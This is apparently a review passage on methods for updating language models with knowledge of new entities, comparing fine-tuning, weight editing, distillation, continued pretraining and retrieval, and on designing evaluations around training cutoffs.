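ECBD consists of Wikipedia sentences from *Entity Cloze By Date*. Many of its answers would be hard for a person to work out from the entity's definition. For example, the missing words in a sentence about Brexit are "free movement", but the definition mentions only the British withdrawal from the EU. ECBD-Easy keeps items whose answer is in the definition. In one, the definition places the Mangum Fire in Arizona and the missing word is "Arizona".

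Onoe and colleagues wrote the sentences in Entity Inferences by hand, each with 6 to 12 answer choices. The definition states some of the answers, such as an occupation, and the model has to infer the others. For example, it should choose "funny" for *The Great* because the show is a comedy-drama.

### Fine-tuning, MEND and ROME

Fine-tuning here means a few more steps of each model's usual pretraining exercise, with the definition as the only text.

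MEND starts from the same gradient as fine-tuning, but passes it through a small extra network that turns it into a change to the weights. Its developers train this network in advance to alter one fact and leave others unchanged. Each update then takes little compute, but a separate MEND network has to be trained for each language model.

ROME treats part of a language model as a lookup table, where the name of a subject retrieves stored information about it. It calculates a small change to one layer so that the name retrieves different information. ROME needs each fact written as a subject, a relation and an object, and most definitions don't split that way. For example, converting a sentence that defined the 2020 UEFA Super Cup as the 45th edition of the competition produced "UEFA" as the subject and "was the" as the object.

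ROME also has trouble when nothing in the sentence is familiar to the model. Onoe and colleagues used it to teach GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, that Lawrence Palmer runs Apple, and the model then wrote that Palmer had designed Macintosh computers. When they replaced Apple with "State Powers", which was also unfamiliar, the model wrote that Palmer was famous for a role in a television series. A new company with a little-known founder would cause the same problem.

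### Results for GPT-Neo

The table gives accuracy for Entity Inferences and perplexity on the missing words for the other two tests.

| Method | Entity Inferences | Same test, other entities | ECBD | ECBD-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 34.1% | 34.1% | 38.8 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 57.7% | 18.3% | 36.8 | 12.1 |
| Fine-tuning, last layer only | 48.8% | 16.4% | 38.7 | 19.6 |
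| MEND | 41.8% | 34.4% | 48.6 | 12.6 |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0% | 34.1% | 22.5 | 3.2 |
| Unrelated definition in the prompt | 27.7% | 34.1% | 55.1 | 35.7 |

On the multiple-choice test, fine-tuning works nearly as well as putting a definition in the prompt, but accuracy on other entities falls by almost half. The training settings probably explain much of this drop. For Entity Inferences, the researchers used twice as many passes over the sentence as for ECBD and a learning rate about 170 times as high. The learning rate controls the size of each change to the weights.

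With the gentler settings on ECBD, fine-tuning did almost no harm but lowered perplexity by only 5%, while putting the definition in the prompt lowered it by 42%. Stronger training did not help. In a separate run at ten times the learning rate, perplexity rose with the number of passes. MEND raised perplexity by a quarter. It may have made the definition's own words more probable at the expense of the correct ones, since it did well on ECBD-Easy, where the answer is one of those words.

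Fine-tuning also raised T5's accuracy on Entity Inferences, from 42.9% to 64.7%, but left its ECBD perplexity at 17.0, while putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 12.4. On GPT-2 XL, ROME reached 54.3% on the multiple-choice test, compared with 62.9% for fine-tuning, but it did less damage to the model's knowledge of other entities. Its perplexity on the Wikipedia sentences was above 100, and Onoe and colleagues left those results out of their main comparison because the sentences don't suit ROME.

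### Words shared by the definition and the test

Fine-tuning helped when the missing words were already in the definition. For ECBD items where they were not, most changes were close to zero. Onoe and colleagues also used a looser measure of overlap, the share of distinct words that the definition and the test sentence have in common. More overlap went with larger gains on Entity Inferences but had almost no relationship with gains on ECBD, so sharing a topic and some vocabulary was not enough to produce gains there.

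They then fine-tuned GPT-Neo on the test sentences to estimate the upper limit of what any update could achieve. Training on the definition came reasonably close to this limit on ECBD-Easy but fell far short on ECBD. The model therefore learns to repeat the words of a one-sentence definition but draws few useful inferences from it.

*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) proposes an explanation for such failures. A model can memorise a new statement about which country Sydney is in, yet fail to name the capital of that country. The researchers found that some layers held the new fact in a usable form, but the model did not reliably use it when linking it to a second fact. Moving the stored information between layers improved the answers without further training. This suggests that the failure comes from where fine-tuning stores a fact, at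 least for questions that link two facts.

### Entities that the Pile already covered

Onoe and colleagues chose their dates so that the models would not have seen the entities. This is only partly true for GPT-Neo, since the Pile runs into 2020. If the entities are spread evenly over the 21 months, about a seventh of them are from January to March 2020, before the cutoff for the Pile's Wikipedia dump and most of its web text. Others are from the following months, which the Pile's medical articles and some of its smaller sources cover.

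This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret. GPT-Neo may complete a sentence about Brexit correctly because of what it read in pretraining, so its perplexity of 38.8 isn't that of a model that has never seen any of the names. Some of the fine-tuning gain could also come from strengthening old knowledge.

This problem does not affect the gap between fine-tuning and putting the definition in the prompt, because both methods are tested on the same sentences. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, so it could not have read about events in 2020. Fine-tuning lowered its perplexity by 8%, while putting the definition in the prompt lowered it by 38%.

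The invented people in Entity Inferences avoid the problem. One is Leighanna Smith, defined as an American film director born in 1970. No page about her existed when the Pile and C4 were collected, so there is no need to consider announcement dates or late sources. But the questions are simple, such as what she does for a living. The published test may also be in the training data of models trained after 2023, so even invented people may not be new to them.

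### Updating by distillation

Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, tried to make a model behave as if the definition were in its prompt. Their method works in three steps:

1. A language model writes five short continuations of the definition, each containing the entity's name.
2. One copy of the model, the teacher, reads the definition and then calculates its predictions for the words after the name.
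3. A second copy, the student, makes the same predictions without the definition, and training adjusts its weights to match the teacher's.

The training measures the mismatch at each word with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability that the teacher gives word $w$ and $q(w)$ is the student's. Suppose the text so far is "ChatGPT can". The teacher gives "answer" a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.1, with the remainder on one other word. The divergence is $0.6\ln 6 + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.9)$, or about 0.75, and training raises the student's probability for "answer". Where the definition makes no difference to the prediction, the divergence is zero and the weights stay as they are. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such filter and pushes the model towards every word in the sentence.

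Padmanabhan and colleagues also tested Wikipedia sentences about entities from 2022, which the Pile cannot cover. GPT-Neo's perplexity started at 31.0, which is not comparable with the starting point in the earlier experiment because the sentences are different. Fine-tuning lowered it to 28.5, distillation to 25.3, and putting the definition in the prompt to 21.9. Distillation therefore achieved about 63% of the reduction from the prompt, or 55% when GPT-Neo wrote its own continuations instead of relying on the stronger GPT-3.5.

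Distillation also did less damage. On Entity Inferences it raised GPT-Neo's accuracy to 65.9%, while accuracy on other entities fell only from 34.1% to 32.5%. It worked well overall for up to 150 entities at once, though GPT-Neo's predictions on unrelated sentences got worse. MEMIT, a successor to ROME designed for many edits, raised perplexity when used for more than 25 entities. Even 150 entities is far fewer than a model would need to learn to stay current.

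Chat models can lose more skills than those pretrained models, because developers have also trained them to follow instructions, reason and write code. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 chat model on new documents. Its score for following instructions fell by nearly 15 points and its score in mathematics by over 25. Across tasks, skills that had improved more during the developer's training after pretraining also declined more, with a correlation of about 0.9.

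In their remedy, DiSC, the teacher predicts a document's next sentence from its opening, and the student learns to make the same predictions without the opening. DiSC needs no generated continuations. It limited both losses to less than 5 points and taught the model more of the new material than fine-tuning did. *RoDeL* (2026) describes a related design that leaves the original weights unchanged. The model answers generated questions with the document in its prompt, and a small removable add-on learns to reproduce the answers without the document.

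### Continuing pretraining on newer web text

Continued pretraining exposes a model to billions of words of recent text, so a new entity may appear on many pages and in many contexts. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (September 2026) tested this approach on six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model further on FineWeb-Edu pages crawled after its cutoff, using either 6 billion tokens of the highest-rated pages or 40 billion tokens from a looser selection. All the training ran on one computer with eight Nvidia H200 processors.

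They then asked the models true-or-false and multiple-choice questions that a program had written from daily news. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible answer equal weight. Five of the six models improved on questions from after their cutoff, by 0.043 on average across all six. Five also improved on older questions, by an average of 0.027. The researchers attribute this to the crawls, which revisit many old pages and so train the models again on what they already knew.

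A further test helps separate new facts from general improvement. Its questions are about pages published after the newest training text, so the models could not have read those pages.

| Model | Gain on questions after the old cutoff | Gain on questions after the new training text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion weights | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | +0.05 | +0.02 |
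| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Average | +0.043 | +0.028 |

About two thirds of the average gain of 0.043 also appears on events that the models had no chance to read about. Öncel and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned something more general than particular pages. Perhaps only 0.015 of the gain comes from learning about the new events, and scores varied by about that much when the researchers repeated a training run. The 0.015 is a rough estimate because the two sets of questions differ, but 0.043 should not be read as the amount of news the models learned.

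The models also forgot a good deal, which the average does not show. On true-or-false questions from after its cutoff, the larger OLMo 2 model changed 25.3% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.1% from right to wrong. Across 191 comparisons, models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each additional one they gained. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a model that guesses on a true-or-false question will often change its answer after any training. General ability held up better, and every model's average accuracy on 13 standard tests stayed within 0.01 of the original.

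Several findings make the method more practical. Most models learned as much from the 6 billion tokens of highly rated text as from the 40 billion. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights, did about as well as full training when the matrices were large enough. It needed less memory but took as long. Updating one Llama model in three half-year steps gave scores close to those of a single large update, so regular updating did not make the forgetting accumulate.

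They gave the models the extra training before the fine-tuning that produces a chat model, and report that the gains remain afterwards. Their figures support this for OLMo 2 but not clearly for Llama 3.1. Three versions of Llama 3.1 with the extra training had average scores of 0.42, 0.445 and 0.47 on questions after the cutoff, compared with 0.445 without it.

These results look far more favourable than those for the Qwen chat model, but the experiments differed in their starting models and training text. Öncel and colleagues trained models that had not yet learned chat skills, using web text that included a lot of familiar material. The Qwen model already had chat skills to lose and was trained only on a narrow set of new documents. A company that can repeat its own fine-tuning may therefore find continued pretraining fairly safe, while someone who has only the finished chat model should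 expect side effects.

The experiment has no separate results for new names. The extra text, like the original corpus, must include enough pages about a new name for the model to learn it, and a collection of educational pages may contain little about a new singer. Mousavi and colleagues found that further training on Wikipedia taught models little or nothing about entities that were rare in the original pretraining text.

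### Search against changes to the weights

In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) compared retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which pastes search results into the prompt, with several ways of changing the model's weights. They used language models to extract dated facts from Wikipedia for January 2024 to October 2025, such as who was the world's richest person on a given day. All the models they tested had cutoffs before this period. Some questions need one new fact, and others need several dates or entities. The table shows exact-match accuracy for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

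| Method | One new fact | Several dates | Several entities | Facts from before 2024 | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 11% | 1% | 2% | 46% | 46% |
| ROME | 3% | 1% | 0% | 11% | 45% |
| MEMIT | 8% | 1% | 0% | 25% | 43% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 71% | 4% | 10% | 35% | 40% |
| Simple search | 80% | 40% | 17% | 11% | 45% |
| Chronos | 92% | 64% | 61% | 50% | 51% |

Fine-tuning does well on single facts here but did badly on the Wikipedia sentences of 2023. These results are consistent because a question about one fact requires the model to repeat what it learned, as ECBD-Easy did. When the model has to combine facts, accuracy falls to 10% or less, although the model may have stored each fact.

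The editing methods made the model perform worse than it did with no update, even on single new facts. These methods change a few weights to fit one fact, and the researchers suggest that successive edits interfere with each other, which a test of a single edit would not reveal.

Simple search did worst on older facts because its database contained only new ones. For a question about the richest person in 2014, it retrieved entries for 2024 and 2025, and the model answered from those. Liu and colleagues designed Chronos, which also considers dates when it searches, arranges the results on a timeline and asks the model to add relevant history from memory. Without that last step, GPT-4o's accuracy on old facts fell from 64% to 6%.

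The test favours search in one respect. The researchers generated the questions from the same collection of facts that the search tool uses, so the collection always contains a clean statement of the right answer. The open web may not. But most of the old-fact problem would disappear for a wholly new entity, because it has no earlier history for a search result to displace.

### Recalling an update and using it

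In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use a medical finding in more than one form. The findings were comparisons of cancer treatments from clinical studies, such as that one drug combination works less well than another for colon cancer. They gave five models 283 updates from 2025 onwards in 48 weekly batches, using 12 methods. After each batch, they asked for the comparison directly, reworded the question, reversed the order of the treatments, asked for an open-ended comparison, and asked for a treatment recommendation.

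Continued training on the updates raised scores by 49 percentage points on the original question, 36 on the reworded one and 19 with the treatments reversed. It made almost no difference to the open-ended comparison or the recommendation. MEMOIR, an editing method that stores updates in an added memory, gained 60 points on the original question and 51 on the reworded one, but its gains then shrank in the same way on the other tests. GRACE, another such method, gained 46 points on the original question but only half a point on the reworded one, so the edit in effect worked only for the original wording.

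In this test, keyword search raised scores by only 11 points on the original question, and the correct document was among its top three results only about 40% of the time. When the researchers put the correct evidence in the prompt, scores rose by roughly 20 to 50 points on every kind of question, including recommendations. The models could therefore use the findings, and much of the difficulty was in finding them. Searching for a new entity may be easier, because an unusual name identifies the right pages better than a comparison between treatments that appear in many studies.

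Models also quickly lost much of what they learned from each weekly batch. Continued training gained up to 50 points on the current batch but lost 20 to 30 of them on earlier batches, and MEMOIR lost 32 of its 48 points. Continued training also reduced general abilities by 3.5% to 5.6%. The losses were much larger for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which edit the weights directly, and included other facts about cancer treatment.

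Few of these updates involve entirely new names, since most compare treatments that doctors already use. Thede and colleagues repeated the experiment with four methods on changed facts from Wikidata to check whether the pattern held outside medicine. Recall rose by 38 to 76 points, but accuracy on questions that link several facts did not improve.

### Choosing a method for a wholly new entity

The table compares the methods for an entity that is absent from a model's training text.

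| Method | What the model can do afterwards | Cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition or search result in the prompt | Answer and draw simple inferences immediately, if the text is relevant | More text to process with every request, and an index to maintain for search | None on the weights, but irrelevant text can mislead the model |
| Editing the weights (MEND, ROME, MEMIT) | Sometimes repeat a stated fact, rarely infer anything from it | Little per edit, though MEND needs a new network for each model | Damage to other facts, which grows with the number of edits |
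| Distillation from a definition | Draw some of the inferences that a prompt allows | Generated text and training for each entity | Small in tests of up to 150 entities |
| Continued pretraining | Answer some questions if the entity appears on enough pages | Billions of tokens and several processors, repeated for each update | Some correct answers lost, and chat skills at risk if the model already has them |

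For a single new entity, a definition in the prompt is the best choice. It needs no training, the developer can correct it at any time, and in almost every test it led to better inferences than changing the weights. Onoe and colleagues' objection about scale applies when there are many entities. If a definition takes 40 tokens, describing 10,000 entities in every prompt would take 400,000 tokens. A search tool that finds three passages of 200 tokens adds 600 tokens, however many entities the database covers.

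Search avoids the problem of length, but it has to find the right passage. This is hardest for entities that share a name with something older, such as the serial *Dracula*, because the model may have learned so much about the older one that it fails to reject a wrong result. If the program lets the model decide whether to search, the model may also mistake an unfamiliar name for a familiar one and answer from its training instead.

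Continued pretraining makes more sense when a developer wants to update a model on a whole period, in which thousands of entities appear in one another's stories. Someone who asks about a new law may not name the minister who proposed it, so a search might miss the minister's background. A model trained on many pages about both could connect them, though tests so far give little evidence that it would. Öncel and colleagues asked mostly about single events, and in MedKIT the gains from training disappeared once the model had to apply what it had learned.

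Editing the weights with ROME or MEMIT is the least promising way to teach a model about a new entity, because the model stores little or nothing about the name for these methods to change. Distillation is more promising because it can start from a plain definition, but none of these experiments used it to teach a model the many thousands of new names that appear in a year.

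## Designing tests of knowledge update around the cutoff

To show that an update taught a model something, a tester has to know that the model lacked the information beforehand. Otherwise the tester may credit the update with a correct answer that came from pretraining. Researchers try to rule this out in several ways, all of which can fail. Some pick entities that came into existence after the model's cutoff. Others make up false facts or whole fictional events, or ask the model every question before they update it.

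### Entities that began after the cutoff

In *AgREE*, Zhao, Conia and colleagues (2025) tested a program they had built that uses DeepSeek-V3 and web search to fill in missing facts, such as who appears in a television series. They wanted to test it on entities the model could not already know, and relied on dates alone to choose them. The test set has 3,664 facts about 332 Wikidata entities with inception dates between January and May 2025. They give July 2024 as DeepSeek-V3's cutoff and conclude that its weights hold no knowledge of these entities.

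That is probably right for most of them, but the set includes films, albums and television series, which companies often announce long before release.

Some of the answers are also easy to guess. For example, the answer to a question about the genre of *Love Scout*, a South Korean series, is romantic drama. SimKGC, an older system that works from short descriptions and does not search, ranked the correct answer first for 14.8% of the questions. The search program scored 45.2%, so up to a third of its score may reflect guessing.

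A test like this goes out of date as developers train newer models. The 332 entities were new to a model with a cutoff in July 2024, but Claude Fable 5.1 has training data up to June 2026, which may cover all of them. Its score would mix old knowledge with whatever the update added. Researchers can replace the entities every year, but this also changes the difficulty of the questions. In *Entity Cloze By Date*, questions about entities from 2020 were harder than those about entities from 2019, even with the entities' names removed.

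*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared Wikidata dumps from April 2021 and April 2023 and built 1,868 test items from the changes, such as Rishi Sunak replacing Boris Johnson as British prime minister. GPT-J was trained on the Pile, which predates these changes, so it could not have read about them. But newer models soon learned such changes in pretraining, as Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*.

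### Differences between two snapshots

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *TemporalWiki*, found new facts automatically by comparing monthly snapshots of Wikipedia and Wikidata from August to December 2021. They used every new or altered Wikipedia sentence as training text for the update. For the test, they classed a Wikidata fact as changed if the earlier snapshot did not contain it.

There were 1,209,272 changed facts between August and September 2021. Keeping only those whose subject had a new or altered Wikipedia article that also mentioned the object left 2,329. A few rules about wording, such as a five-word limit for the object, reduced the total to 1,776.

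Even those 1,776 facts may not all be new. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers also add old facts that were missing, just as an ancient queen could enter Wikidata in 2022. Other additions are clearly news, such as the article on the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, which is in the December 2021 snapshot but not in November's.

The model they started from provides a rough check. It was a GPT-2 model that they had trained further on the whole August 2021 snapshot, so facts that changed later should be harder for it to predict than facts that stayed the same. The table gives its perplexity on both groups before any update. (The values are high because the test strings subject, relation and object together without making a natural sentence.)

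| Snapshots compared | Unchanged facts | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|
| August and September | 386 | 365 |
| September and October | 357 | 416 |
| October and November | 351 | 421 |
| November and December | 357 | 452 |

The changed facts were slightly easier in the first comparison and 17% to 26% harder in the others. The first result is a reason not to assume that the September facts were new, though it doesn't prove that they were old, because the two groups concern different subjects.

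Later tests use the same idea on more text. *TiC-LM* covers 61 months, with 10,000 changed and 10,000 unchanged passages for each month. *Carpe Diem* (2023) describes a test built from snapshots between February and August 2023. The test leaves out articles with few edits, which removes trivial corrections, but an overdue rewrite of an old article would still pass the filter.

Zhong and colleagues were stricter because they found that most differences between their two Wikidata dumps were changes in classification, such as relabelling the *Encyclopédie* from an encyclopedia to a written work. They kept only six kinds of fact, such as a country's head of government, for which a new entry usually reflects a real change. The resulting test is cleaner for changed facts but has no questions about entirely new entities.

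### False facts about real things

A false fact seems certain to be new to a model, because few texts would state it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME, also describes CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 records built around false facts. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The test also includes questions about similar subjects, whose answers should not change. After two of the editing methods taught GPT-2 XL that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model also described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist.

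Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of cases, and GPT-J did so in 16.3%, presumably because they had never learned the true answer. An editing method that did nothing would therefore appear to succeed on more than a fifth of the edits to GPT-2 XL. Testers need to report the unedited model's score alongside the edited model's.

The largest part of MQuAKE asks questions whose answers depend on a chain of facts that includes false ones. One question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The true chain runs from Andrew Stanton to Pixar to Emeryville. The edits make James Watt the creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the correct answer becomes Beijing.

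Zhong and colleagues kept only chains whose true facts GPT-J could recall one at a time, since there is no way to tell whether an edit changed an answer the model could never give. But this check applies only to GPT-J. Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion weights that they also tested, could recall all the facts in a chain for only 62% of the items. In September 2024 they corrected a subset of 3,000 items because some of its edits conflicted with others.

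The main objection to false facts is that they contradict so much else that a model has learned. Zheng and colleagues estimated the extent of this contradiction by counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of an edited fact and its original answer. The table includes their alternative test, ParallelEvents.

| Test | Pairs that share at least 1,000 articles | Example of a pair | Articles with both |
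|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE, false facts | 38.43% | United Kingdom and Europe | 120,340 |
| CounterFact | 10.16% | Mozambique and Africa | 34,815 |
| ParallelEvents | 0.39% | South Whittier and Los Angeles County | 123 |

Counts of articles that mention two names are only a rough guide, because an article can mention both without stating how they are related. Still, an edit that moves the United Kingdom to Oceania conflicts with an enormous amount of text. The edit also makes some questions unanswerable, such as which countries are likely to win the 2028 European football championship.

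After edits of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 17.86% of related questions correctly. It isn't clear whether Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the edits or put them in the prompt, because they describe fine-tuning in the main text and prompting in an appendix. The conflict with older knowledge probably explains only part of the failure, since models also do badly when they have to combine several true new facts.

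### Fictional events from the 2030s

ParallelEvents avoids these contradictions by setting its 41 invented events in the future, from 2030 to 2035. They include disasters, elections and sports seasons. Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the Wikidata entries for real events of the same type and had it write new entries in the same form. One invented event, Typhoon Kael, hits Japan with winds of 130 knots and causes floods in Okinawa.

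Two people then checked the events for consistency, for example that a storm's severity matched its wind speed and that no two disasters happened at the same place and time. They discarded 27% of the events and had new ones generated, and they corrected 35% of the entities in the accepted events by hand. The work took about 350 hours.

No real text describes invented events, so the same questions can test models with different cutoffs. A test based on real news would need different questions for a model from 2024 and a model from 2026.

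Using fictional future events makes the test less realistic. The set covers only six topics, and its facts are clean and consistent, whereas early reports of a real disaster often contradict one another. Some of the content is also familiar to models, since the fictional 2034 World Cup uses real current players for half of its squads and models already know a lot about the competition. The future dates may also make chat models more likely to decline questions, which may partly explain why Llama 3.1 declined 73% of them when used with methods that search a network of facts.

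A model can also answer some questions correctly by guessing. An answer about an event's consequences counts as correct if it names one relevant effect and the right trend, so a model could be marked correct for guessing that insurance costs rise after a hurricane. After ROME edits, Llama 3.1 answered 6.7% of single-fact questions correctly but 13.4% of questions about consequences.

Synapse, a method that trains the model on generated articles and questions, scored 74% overall with Llama 3.1, against 64% for the best setting that put the facts in the prompt. Nearly all of that advantage comes from questions about consequences. On single facts, Synapse did worse, scoring 88% against 96%.

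Tests built on fictional events can also go out of date, because developers may train new models on the published test. Zheng and colleagues propose moving the dates forward, so that a hurricane in 2030 becomes one in 2043, or reshuffling details such as places and winners. Reshuffling should protect the test better, because moving a date would leave everything else in the story unchanged, and a model trained on the first version would already have been trained on most of the new one.

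### Asking each question before the update

Lai and Huang (2026) group the questions in *FutureBench* by date, but they determine what each model knows by testing it. Each model first receives every question without supporting text, along with an instruction to reply "NOT_SUPPORTED" if it doesn't know the answer. They count a question as known to a model only if its reply is correct.

One test used 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the cutoffs of the five models in the table. Another 1,802 questions were about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after all the cutoffs.

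| Model | Reported cutoff | Correct on earlier events | Correct on later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 41% | 1.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 | 53% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | June 2024 | 60% | 4.8% |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | 62% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 78% | 4.6% |

DeepSeek-V3 missed most of the questions from before its cutoff, so a model does not necessarily know everything from before that date. Cutoff dates are a much better guide to what a model does not know, but o4-mini still answered about 180 questions from after its cutoff correctly. Some of these are about older facts. For example, one based on a news story from April 2026 is about the office that Justin Fairfax held in Virginia from 2018 to 2022. Another is about the date Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, which the company had announced years in advance.

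Separating known from unknown questions matters because models respond differently to new information when they already know the answer. Lai and Huang also gave each model a passage that supported a false answer. With a basic prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 33% of the earlier questions it had answered correctly and 76% of the others. The result of a test that mixes the two kinds of question therefore depends on the proportion of each.

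The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. When the basic prompt told o4-mini to resolve conflicts in favour of the answer it believed was correct, the model adopted the false answer for 34% of the earlier questions. When a second prompt asked it to check whether the passage was reliable but to treat it as the main source, it adopted the false answer for 87%. A tester who compares definitions in the prompt should therefore keep the instructions the same.

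Asking the model first is the most direct check, but one reply per question can mislead. A lucky guess makes an unknown fact look known. A cautious model may also decline a question it could have answered, as GPT-5 did with many financial facts in the tests by Qian and colleagues. Testers can reduce both errors by wording each question several ways and adding a version that makes the model choose an answer.

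Lai and Huang recommend two comparisons for later models. The first repeats the old questions to show how models change on identical material. The second uses questions about newer events, and they advise reporting its results separately because the new questions may differ in difficulty. They repeat the initial check for every model.

### Telling a model to forget

If an instruction could make a new model behave as if its training had stopped years earlier, any past event could serve as a test item. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how well such instructions work, using three sets of questions from Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025). The sets cover facts that have changed, words that have gained new meanings, and outcomes that depend on events after the imposed cutoff.

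They compared a plain instruction to forget everything after a given date with a longer prompt that has the model restate its cutoff and then briefly recall relevant facts, with their years, before it answers. The table shows how often each model answered as if it had no later knowledge, first with the plain instruction and then with the longer prompt.

| Model | Changed facts | Word meanings | Outcomes of later events |
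|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 68.1%, 80.3% | 68.5%, 68.8% | 39.0%, 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7%, 74.3% | 66.8%, 71.1% | 50.5%, 66.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.7%, 78.8% | 66.6%, 68.3% | 61.6%, 70.2% |

The questions about changed facts have two options, so random guessing would score about 50%. The outcome questions are the hardest because they don't mention the later event, and the model has to leave it out of its reasoning. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its score on these questions from 50.5% to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning brings up more facts from after the cutoff.

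They also asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with the cutoff set to the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. The plain instruction succeeded 72.0% of the time and the longer prompt 89.5%. These rates may overstate how well the model separates earlier from later events. The correct answer was always "No", so a model that became more inclined to answer "No" in general would score well without separating them.

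A model that successfully follows an instruction to ignore facts after a given date still has those facts in its weights, as Qian and colleagues' test of GPT-5 showed. Such an instruction therefore cannot prepare a model for a test of fine-tuning or editing, because the training could strengthen what the weights already store.

### Leaks past the stated cutoff

Tests that rely on dates need a reliable cutoff, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that the cutoff dates developers publish are not guaranteed. Developers publish them to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to separate training data from test data. A date may also cover only the pretraining text, while developers keep collecting human ratings of answers for later stages of training.

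One of the paper's examples is GPT-4o, with a reported cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the prompt included an instruction that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, and city, San Francisco. Officials announced the meeting only on 8 November, but the paper notes that newspapers had already in October discussed a November visit, so the model may have guessed the date.

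One recommendation is to leave a few months between the training cutoff and the first test item. Using only items that postdate the model's release is a stricter rule, since developers rarely change the weights of a released version. As cutoffs move closer to release dates, the two rules give nearly the same start date for the test.

A web search can give the wrong date for an entity's first mention. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but mentioned the prize. Site owners can update pages without changing the date, and a sidebar may show current headlines next to an old article. A tester could therefore date a name too early and reject a suitable entity. The opposite error is more serious. If the search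 engine misses the earliest page, the tester may date the name too late and accept an entity that was already in the training text.

The wording of a question can also reveal its answer. Some researchers generate forecasting questions from news reports after the event. One such question asks whether someone will find a body inside a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers exceeded 80% accuracy on one set of generated yes-or-no questions by using such shortcuts. A test of knowledge update built from news reports could have the same fault, making a model that has learned nothing about the events appear well informed.

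### A worked example with GPT-Neo and the Omicron variant

Suppose a researcher wants to teach GPT-Neo about the Omicron variant and needs to show that the update worked. The procedure has five steps.

1. **Find the end date of each source.** Several of the Pile's sources have no stated end date, so the safe limit for GPT-Neo is the collection's release on 1 January 2021. For a chat model, the researcher would also need the date of any text used in fine-tuning.

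2. **Find the first mention.** The World Health Organization named the variant in late November 2021, almost 11 months after that limit. The researcher should still search the Pile itself, for example with infini-gram. "Omicron" is a Greek letter and will return many matches, so the researcher has to search for longer phrases and read the results. For comparison, "Megxit" would fail at this step, because it was in the news two months before the Pile's Wikipedia dump. T5 could still be suitable for that word, provided that a search of C4 finds no earlier use.

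3. **Ask without context.** GPT-Neo cannot reliably decline, so the researcher compares probabilities. One sentence might leave a gap for the country that first reported the variant, South Africa. The researcher scores "South Africa" against other countries, then repeats the test with a made-up "Upsilon variant" in place of the real name. If the correct answer is no more probable with the real name, there is no sign that the model knows it. Items that the model gets right with the made-up name are too easy to guess, and the researcher should drop them.

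4. **Test with a definition and with a random one.** The researcher measures the perplexity of the missing words three times: with no added text, after a definition of the variant, and after a definition of something unrelated, such as Hurricane Ida. This shows whether the definition contains useful information or whether any extra text would help.

5. **Update the weights and test again.** The researcher fine-tunes the model on the definition, removes it from the prompt and scores the same items. The result belongs next to the score with the definition in the prompt, along with scores on unrelated entities to detect damage.

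The fourth step needs some care because, in tests by Onoe and colleagues, adding a random definition lowered T5's perplexity but raised GPT-Neo's. It is safer to measure the gain from the lower of two perplexities, the one with no added text or the one with the random definition. For GPT-Neo on entities from 2020 and 2021, this gives a gain of 33%, compared with 51% when measured from the random definition.

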